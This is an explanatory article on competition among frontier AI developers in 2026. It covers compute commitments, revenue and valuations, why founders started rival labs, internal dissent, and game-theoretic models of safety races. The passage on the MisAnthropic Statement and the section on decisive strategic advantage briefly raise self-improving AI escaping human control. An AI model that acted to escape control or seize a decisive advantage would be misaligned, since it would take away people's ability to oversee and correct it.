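# Competition among frontier AI developers and the fear that one will dominate

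## Who is competing, and what do they hope to win?

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leaders in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed by xAI, Meta and a group of Chinese developers. When planning, each considers when its rivals will release their next models, how much computing power they have bought and what they may be holding back. This competition brings better and cheaper products, but it also worries people, including some who work at these companies. They fear that it may push developers to build dangerous systems sooner than any of them would like, and that one developer might win so thoroughly that nobody could restrain it.

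A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December. A *frontier developer*, or *lab*, is a company that trains such models.

### What it takes to build one

Training starts with a huge body of text, computer code and images. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right continuation more probable. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as programming, where software can check the answers, and on examples of the behaviour they want. All this requires good data, researchers who know how to run the process and, above all, *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the electricity to run them.

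Anthropic's recent accounts, which it had to publish before selling shares, show the scale of spending on compute. The company has committed to up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*); a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Its compute commitments total $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about thirteen times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so the company is betting heavily on growth. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. Running short of compute is also expensive. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million loss in the third, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term compute.

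Companies need money to enter this competition, but after that, how they use it seems to matter a good deal. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, argues that cash in this business often translates linearly into model quality, but the companies' accounts fit that claim badly. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, according to a press report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Yet by Parekh's account, the two companies' best public models tie at about 174 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI.

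Followers also have cheaper ways to catch up. They can use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. They can also start from an *open-weight model*, a model whose developer publishes its trained parameters so that others can run and modify it. Neither method supplies the chips a company needs to serve millions of customers.

### Why the strongest model may not be public

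A lab can use a new model itself before it sells access to anyone. Between the end of training and a public release, it tests the model, builds safeguards, cuts the cost of running it and finds enough chips to meet demand. Some of this work is required by the lab's *safety framework*, its published rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. Meanwhile, its researchers may be using the model for *automated AI research*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

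On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a rare look at the size of this gap by publishing the company's internal measure of its base models (models before specialised training). The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A lower score means the model predicts text better. Parekh read the values off OpenAI's chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for its public successor GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The unreleased model therefore improves on GPT-6.2 Astra by more than GPT-6.2 Astra improved on GPT-6 Astra. Its lead is a little over a quarter of the improvement in OpenAI's public models during 2026, from about 0.87 to 0.76, which suggests a gap of roughly three months.

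That is a rough estimate from one company. Pachocki cautions that the score does not correspond to any particular task and leaves out what models gain by reasoning before they answer. Each lab also measures it on its own data, so nobody can use it to compare OpenAI's unreleased model with Anthropic's. A *lead* is how far one developer is ahead, usually measured in months. Public rankings show the lead only in released products, so rivals have to guess how far ahead a developer's unreleased models are.

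### The competitors in December 2026

**Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, leads in revenue and in sales to businesses. Pejic cites a figure that gives Anthropic 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to language models, nearly double OpenAI's share. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, and leaves out much of what Google sells inside larger software packages.

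**OpenAI** still has the dominant consumer product, ChatGPT, but its lead is shrinking. Several early testers said publicly that they disliked the company's latest model, GPT-6.2.

**Google DeepMind**, the AI lab of Google's parent company Alphabet, has the widest base, with its own chips, its own cloud, and outlets for its models from search to smartphones. According to usage data that Forlini cites, its new Neon model has been gaining market share since late November.

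**xAI**, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, makes Grok, and **Meta** makes Llama. Pejic judges that both lack influence in the market. **Chinese developers**, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the strongest open-weight models, which are some months behind the best American models.

Some of these competitors also supply or invest in each other. Alphabet competes with Anthropic, sells it computing power and owns a large stake in it. xAI rents computing power to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites SpaceX's filing for this contract.

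Comparing their revenue takes some care because the press usually quotes a *run rate*, which projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own run rate. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual rate was near $70 billion. Later reports put it at about $50 billion at the end of November and roughly the same two months earlier. The two estimates for late September probably differ mostly because of how revenue was counted. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the revision partly to accounting treatment.

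Revenue over a completed quarter is a more reliable measure. Anthropic reported $16.956 billion for July to September in its filing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in November that the company had revenue of about $10 billion in the same months, which matches what it told investors, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The annual rates in the table are these quarterly figures multiplied by four.

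| Developer | Leading public model | Annual revenue rate, from July–September 2026 | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $68 billion (company filing) | $1.5 trillion at its share sale, November 18, 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | about $40 billion (company president) | $1.25 trillion in a private round, reported November 7, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 | no separate figure | part of Alphabet |

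Anthropic's own run rate, which reflects more recent growth, was $81 billion on October 31. The company warns that this growth will slow, possibly sharply.

The valuations are less certain than the revenue. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) puts the company's implied valuation at $1.5 trillion. By December 4 the shares traded 45% higher, which would value the company at about $2.2 trillion if the total share count were unchanged. Parekh counted only the traded shares during a slump in late November and got $1.2 trillion. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation comes from Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A few private investors agreed to that figure, and no stock market updates it daily.

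Parekh and Pejic, in columns published eight days apart, disagree about who is ahead. Both call the contest a two-horse race, but Parekh says it is between Anthropic and OpenAI, while Pejic says it is between Anthropic and Google.

### Three different prizes

People who talk about "winning" in AI may have any of three prizes in mind.

Commercial leadership, the prize that the table measures, means having the most customers, the most revenue and the easiest access to capital. If the market turned out to be *winner-take-all*, with the first or best competitor getting nearly all of the reward, this prize would be enormous and second place would be worth little. Economists have reasons to doubt that the market works this way.

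Control over very powerful AI means deciding what the most capable systems do and who may use them. Anthropic's founders and lawyers deliberately separated this control from money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company files before selling shares to the public, the seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's stock carries a right to profits. People who buy ordinary shares get a claim on the earnings but very little say over the technology.

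The most extreme form of control is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder overpower or dictate to everyone else. The most commonly proposed route to it is automated AI research, since a lab whose models improve its next models might pull away from the rest. On this route, the commercial prize and control start to overlap. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that such self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

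Influence over how AI is governed is valuable even to a company that leads in nothing else. It includes influence over laws, technical standards, and whose account of the risks officials believe. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), each company is hurrying to list its shares first, partly to establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. An executive may want that standing to argue for strict safety rules or to prevent them, and outsiders will often struggle to tell which.

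A company can win one of these without the others. A lab could hold the strongest system and sell no access to it. The developer of a popular open-weight model may earn little from it and lose control of it on the day of release, but the release limits what regulators can realistically restrict, because they cannot recall the copies. Still, winning one prize helps a company win the others. Revenue pays for compute, compute makes stronger models possible, and governments listen to the companies that have those models.

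### Falling behind and being dominated

A company that fears falling behind is afraid of losing its own customers, investors and good researchers to a rival with a better model. This fear can lead a company to act quickly. In late 2022 OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told staff to fast-track a competing product, according to four people who spoke to Reuters. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

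OpenAI's difficulties in autumn 2026 help explain the fear that one developer will dominate. After the poor reception of GPT-6.2, its revenue stayed flat for two months and came in about 20% below internal expectations, according to anonymous accounts that Forlini relays. The company has also struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round. These are serious setbacks, but a firm with a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet can survive them and try again.

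The fear of being dominated is the fear that another developer will gain so much power that everyone else must accept its terms. People who aren't competing, such as governments and ordinary users, can have this fear too. It was part of why the founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, started their own companies.

Whether a leading AI lab can dominate its rivals depends on whether its lead can grow and what it can do with that lead. A lab that stays three months behind the leader, year after year, is not dominated as long as it can still sell its models and the leader cannot shut it out. But if the leader's models speed up its research, the same three-month gap could grow to six months and then twelve.

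The two fears can also call for different remedies. A company afraid of falling behind wants to keep up. A company afraid of domination might want that too, or it might accept a limit on every developer, including itself. Much of the argument is about *racing*, which means developing faster than one would choose if rivals were not a concern, and *pacing*, which means deliberately developing below full speed so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would otherwise pace the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort.

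If no company gains by slowing down alone, then racing by all of them is what game theorists call an *equilibrium*, a set of choices that no player can improve on for itself by changing only its own. The race can then continue even if every company would prefer that all of them slow down. An accident would mostly harm people outside the company that caused it. Economists call this an *externality*, a harm that one party's choice imposes on others and that the party does not take into account. Customers face a related risk when many of them rely on the same model, which is called a *monoculture*, because the model's errors affect all of them at once.

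Comparing fast and slow development also requires the *hazard*, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Racing may raise the hazard in each month but also shorten the wait for better safeguards, so it could raise or lower the total risk.

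## Why did people who feared a dominant lab start new ones?

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each feared that some other lab would end up in control of very powerful AI, so each group built its own. The best evidence of their reasoning comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that made years of private emails public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

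### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

In 2015 Google was well ahead in AI research, and it had bought DeepMind, the London lab run by Demis Hassabis, the year before. On May 25, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December.

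The founders presented OpenAI as an alternative to DeepMind because they feared that a single tech giant would monopolise the technology, according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*. Altman gave a broader reason on the witness stand, saying that they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," however good that person's intentions, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better than humans across the board. Altman's email is probably better evidence than his testimony, because he wrote it before he had a company to defend, whereas he testified as a defendant whose lawyers were arguing that Musk had wanted sole control.

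### The 2017 fight over who would run OpenAI

In 2017 an OpenAI system beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2 at a live event in Seattle. The win made the small nonprofit a serious rival to Google and made its founders think harder about money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, testified that the win started the discussion of a for-profit company, because progress needed "a big computer". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes what followed as a battle of wills, with Altman and Musk both trying to lead.

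That September, Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, sent the two men an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They said they shared his fear, and so they opposed any structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough. He later proposed folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, but the others resisted, and he left the board in 2018.

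By 2018, Musk thought OpenAI had almost no chance against Google. He told his co-founders that year that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI, which began as a way to keep AI out of Google's hands, eventually got billions from Microsoft and came to depend on it. O'Brien notes that Microsoft was also looking for a way to compete with Google.

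A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed his claims "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk says that Altman and Brockman stole a charity, and he has promised to appeal. OpenAI argues that nobody promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not have control. The founders' emails are reliable evidence of what they told each other but weaker evidence of their motives, since everyone in the 2017 exchange was also bargaining over who would be in charge.

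### The same reasoning at Anthropic and xAI

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the group thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei played a part. Dario Amodei gave a milder explanation in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

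Musk, a former funder of OpenAI, used nearly the same argument for xAI. He now distrusted OpenAI for much the same reason he had once distrusted Google. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training their largest models for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he was starting late but wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI. In July he said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

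### "Better us than them"

All of these founders relied on roughly the same four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. It matters who builds it.
3. We would handle it better than the likely winner.
4. Only a lab at the frontier can influence how things turn out.

Someone will probably build powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part, but a new lab can still change when it happens. Scott told the jury that before ChatGPT most people at Microsoft were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims, so it is far from clear that anyone else would have spent as much on the idea as early as OpenAI and its backers did. OpenAI may have brought powerful AI forward by years.

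Today the premise is also partly circular. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Governments reason the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). If each developer builds because it expects the others to, each can be right that the technology would be built without it, even though it might not be built if they all stopped.

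Who builds powerful AI matters most if making it safe is possible but takes skill and a willingness to accept delay. It matters less if ordinary care is enough, because most developers will manage that, or if no known method works, because careful developers will fail along with careless ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes that Anthropic looks very good if the problems are hard but within reach of its approach, and that if they go well beyond that, "things look rather grim for everyone."

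Who owns the AI also matters if it works exactly as its owner intends, because the owner then has the power. This was the fear in the "Honest Thoughts" email, but it is an awkward reason to start a new lab. If nobody should control AGI, however good their intentions, then replacing one controller with a better-intentioned one does not solve the problem.

**Would the new lab be better?** Every founder thought so, and at least one of them was wrong, since Musk and Altman cannot both have been the safer choice. Outsiders cannot inspect intentions, but they can look at the arrangements meant to keep founders honest. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to dismiss its chief executive and used it in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Whoever was right about Altman, the board could not make its decision stick.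 (While he was out, OpenAI and Anthropic met to discuss a merger, which would have undone the split.)

Nobody has tested Anthropic's arrangements in this way. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Directors may therefore legally give up some profit for safety, but the requirement doesn't specify how much. The trust that elects most of the board is a further check, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. Much therefore still depends on the judgement of seven people, and OpenAI's founders said they wanted to avoid that kind of dependence.

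Working at the frontier offers things that are hard to get elsewhere, such as the strongest models to study, a say in industry practice and the attention of governments. Anthropic calls its version of this argument a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds and its competitors have to match its safety work. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months. They may have done so anyway, since the British government was pressing all three companies for such policies before its AI summit that November.

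To keep this influence, the lab has to stay at the frontier, which means matching its rivals' spending and most of their speed. It cannot slow down for long without losing the position that was supposed to justify its existence. OpenAI tried to provide a way out of the race in its 2018 charter by promising to stop competing if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first.

### Every new lab is another racer

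Even if all four premises are true, they are not enough to justify starting a lab. The founders also have to believe that the good they do will outweigh the harm from speeding up AI development.

A little algebra shows what they are betting on. Let *p* be the chance that the new lab ends up in front, and *d* the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if it leads instead of the likely winner. Let *b* be the reduction that comes from its good example whoever leads, and *s* the extra risk from the haste it causes. Entry lowers the total risk only if

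*pd* + *b* > *s*.

With made-up numbers, a one-in-four chance of leading and a reduction of four percentage points make *pd* one point. If the lab's example changes nothing at other companies, the lab does harm once the added haste outweighs that one point. Anthropic's defenders tend to believe that *b*, the benefit of its example, is large, and its critics that *s*, the harm from added haste, is large, but nobody has measured either.

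In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 people and a working chatbot, Claude. Some of the staff argued against releasing it because they feared other labs would rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Singh recounts in *Anthropic* that Amodei shared enough of this worry to hold Claude back. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, and Anthropic did not formally introduce Claude until the following March. Amodei later told *Time* magazine that he suspected holding Claude back "was the right thing to do."

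Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot first is the strongest evidence that its leaders would give up something valuable for safety, since the first popular chatbot became one of the most successful products in history. It is also good evidence for the objection that new labs add to the race. OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out after learning that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, so Anthropic helped start the race even though it had released nothing.

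In Anthropic's defence, its founders were already in the race before they left OpenAI. Amodei helped develop the core technology that made ChatGPT possible, according to Reuters. At first, the split moved talent from one lab to another and may have slowed OpenAI for a while. That defence weakened as Anthropic raised its own capital and grew from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like push towards ever more powerful models.

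### A resignation, and agreement from inside

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

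Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it is under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems, which would still apply even if Anthropic were the most careful lab.

Coxon's credibility is mixed. He had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it to, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped colleagues justify pushing ahead. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, but he still owns shares in OpenAI.

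The reply that drew the most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". His percentage is a personal judgement that no experiment supports. His remarks about the missing plan carry more weight because he runs the work in question.

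Hubinger's statement weakens the "better us" argument more than Coxon's does. In the terms used above, *d* is large only if a careful lab knows how to do something that a careless one would skip. If nobody knows how to align superintelligence, the main advantage of having Anthropic in front is that it might notice the danger and stop, and it would have to be willing to stop while others continued. Hubinger stayed, though, and someone who believes the work will go ahead regardless can consistently think that the situation is terrible and that leaving would make it slightly worse.

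Anthropic's official response was calmer. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". It also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its policy on when to slow down or add safeguards. These are real measures that answer the suggestion of carelessness, but they don't address Coxon's claim that a private company should not be making this decision.

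Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules for all AI companies. OpenAI says it is also working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents. But New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

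### "Not a safe AI company"

The most public form of the objection came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its safety reputation to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They call on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

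By November 24 it had more than 1,000 signatories (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and an xAI co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, who had once made the same bet. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. He and the safety researchers on the list presumably want different things from Anthropic, but Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, says they share a fear of any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

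Some of these charges are better supported than others. Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The charge about self-improving AI is also well supported, because such AI is part of the company's business plan. The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. Mowshowitz judged a leaked draft bill from Anthropic to be stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. The charge about courting investors has the least support in the prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

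The statement singles out Anthropic because of the gap between the company's words and its conduct. According to its preamble, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, so the statement does not show that Anthropic is more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI. However, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows do consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". In the same article, an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had sought to show "that it’s possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remains true to this vision. Anthropic has clearly succeeded commercially, but the signatories complain that this success has made it harder for the company to stay careful.

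Nate Soares, who signed the statement, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is not confident about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you could do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to require it, regardless of how their lab compares with others. On this view, founders can justify their work by saying that someone will build the technology anyway only while they are trying to prevent that. Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of this standard, and complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans.

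## Why can a race lead developers to take risks that none of them wants?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

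One reason is that much of the danger a lab adds by speeding up falls on others. Economists who model the race mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether more competitors make it more dangerous and whether greater danger makes developers more careful.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

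A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. In equilibrium all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it expects to gain ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case its project is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost balance, which happens at

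*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team's equilibrium safety level is one half, and half of the races end in disaster. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it gets in equilibrium. Neither team can fix this alone, because raising its own safety mainly makes the other team more likely to win.

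The results also depend on what the teams know. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, the race is also safer when teams know less about capabilities. When every team's capability is visible to all, the leading team knows exactly how far ahead it is and takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead makes its project dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has no special reason to take risks in either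 of these ways.

Adding teams generally makes a race more dangerous, but it lowers the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and they rarely win when there are many competitors.

### Do extra competitors make it worse?

Changing how the race ends can reverse the result. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which every developer ends up with a product, and they then compete on how powerful their products are. No single developer ends the race by finishing first. If the least restrained product crosses some unknown threshold, all the developers suffer a catastrophe.

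Caution is hard to justify for any developer except the boldest. A firm that is more careful than its boldest rival loses strength without reducing the danger, because the rival's product determines how great the danger is. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless, to a degree that depends only on the one that most wants to win. Polborn illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton wrote that he had at first thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. In Polborn's model, one participant with Compton's scruples does not make the race any safer.

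The temptation to take slightly more risk than everyone else is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of developers. That is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more developers. A single developer would be safer than two, and two are therefore the worst case, at least if winning is worth less to them than avoiding catastrophe.

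Polborn also co-authored a model with the opposite result. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and the first to reach AGI wins a prize. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

So the effect of an extra lab depends on what the labs are racing for. The market for chatbots and coding tools looks more like Polborn's earlier model, since several products coexist and customers choose among them. A race for a decisive strategic advantage, which only one lab can win, is closer to the other two models. Anyone who uses game theory to argue for fewer labs, or more, is therefore assuming a particular kind of race.

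### When a firm would stop

In all three of these models, developers choose only once, but real labs watch each other and react. Fudenberg and Koh therefore study two firms whose technology keeps advancing until they decide to stop for good. Along the way they risk a catastrophe that would permanently end both firms' profits. This risk depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology advances. It comes from building the technology, not from using it, so once both firms stop, they can safely profit from what they have built.

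A firm weighs two rates. Going a little further raises its future profits by some percentage, and it also exposes those profits to the hazard. It should stop once

∂ log π / ∂*t* ≤ λ(*t*),

where π is its profit, *t* its own level of technology and λ the hazard. If another month of development would raise all future profits by 3% and the hazard is 2% a month, the firm carries on. At a hazard of 4% it stops. The size of the profits drops out, because the profits that development would enlarge are the same ones that a catastrophe would destroy. Harm to everyone else drops out too, since the firm never counted it.

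Competition makes firms go further than this rule suggests they should. Each firm expects a small push to bring an advantage, but its rival makes the same push and the advantage disappears. At worst, two firms go as far as one firm would if it kept expecting its rival to stop at any moment. With one set of example values, a firm whose rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two close rivals could go on for up to 3.5.

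If two competing firms can each see at once when the other stops, they go no further than the point beyond which a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too than extend its lead. Each firm knows this about the other, so it can stop first and count on its rival to follow.

#### Slow news

If news that one firm has stopped reaches its rival slowly, the firm that stops first loses business because its technology stands still while its rival's improves. The danger also continues because the rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in catastrophe. Both firms stop in other equilibria, but they are not guaranteed to reach one.

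Slow news of a rival's stop doesn't by itself seem to be much of an obstacle to stopping when the danger is high and each firm is sure that the other is sensible. In one example, with time measured in years, racing brings catastrophe after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and it discounts the future at 10%. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, which is a very long time for a stop to stay secret.

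#### Distrust

The picture is worse when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it could also be a firm that simply doesn't believe in the danger. Keep the same numbers and let news take two years on average. Their formulas then give three cases:

- If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, racing forever is the only equilibrium.
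- Between about 9% and 17%, racing forever and stopping at once are both equilibria.
- Above 17%, two rational firms will probably stop. At a 50% chance, the probability that they race forever is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is very large. If the hazard falls from 1 to 0.6 a year, the same formulas imply that anything other than endless racing is possible only if there is at least a 38% chance that the rival is rational. Firms need more trust to cooperate when the danger is smaller, because a firm that stops alone then loses more and avoids less danger.

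Faster news that a rival has stopped can even do harm. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and the hazard is back at 1. If the news takes three years to arrive, both firms can stop together. If it takes one year, they race forever, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, one firm can again stop first.

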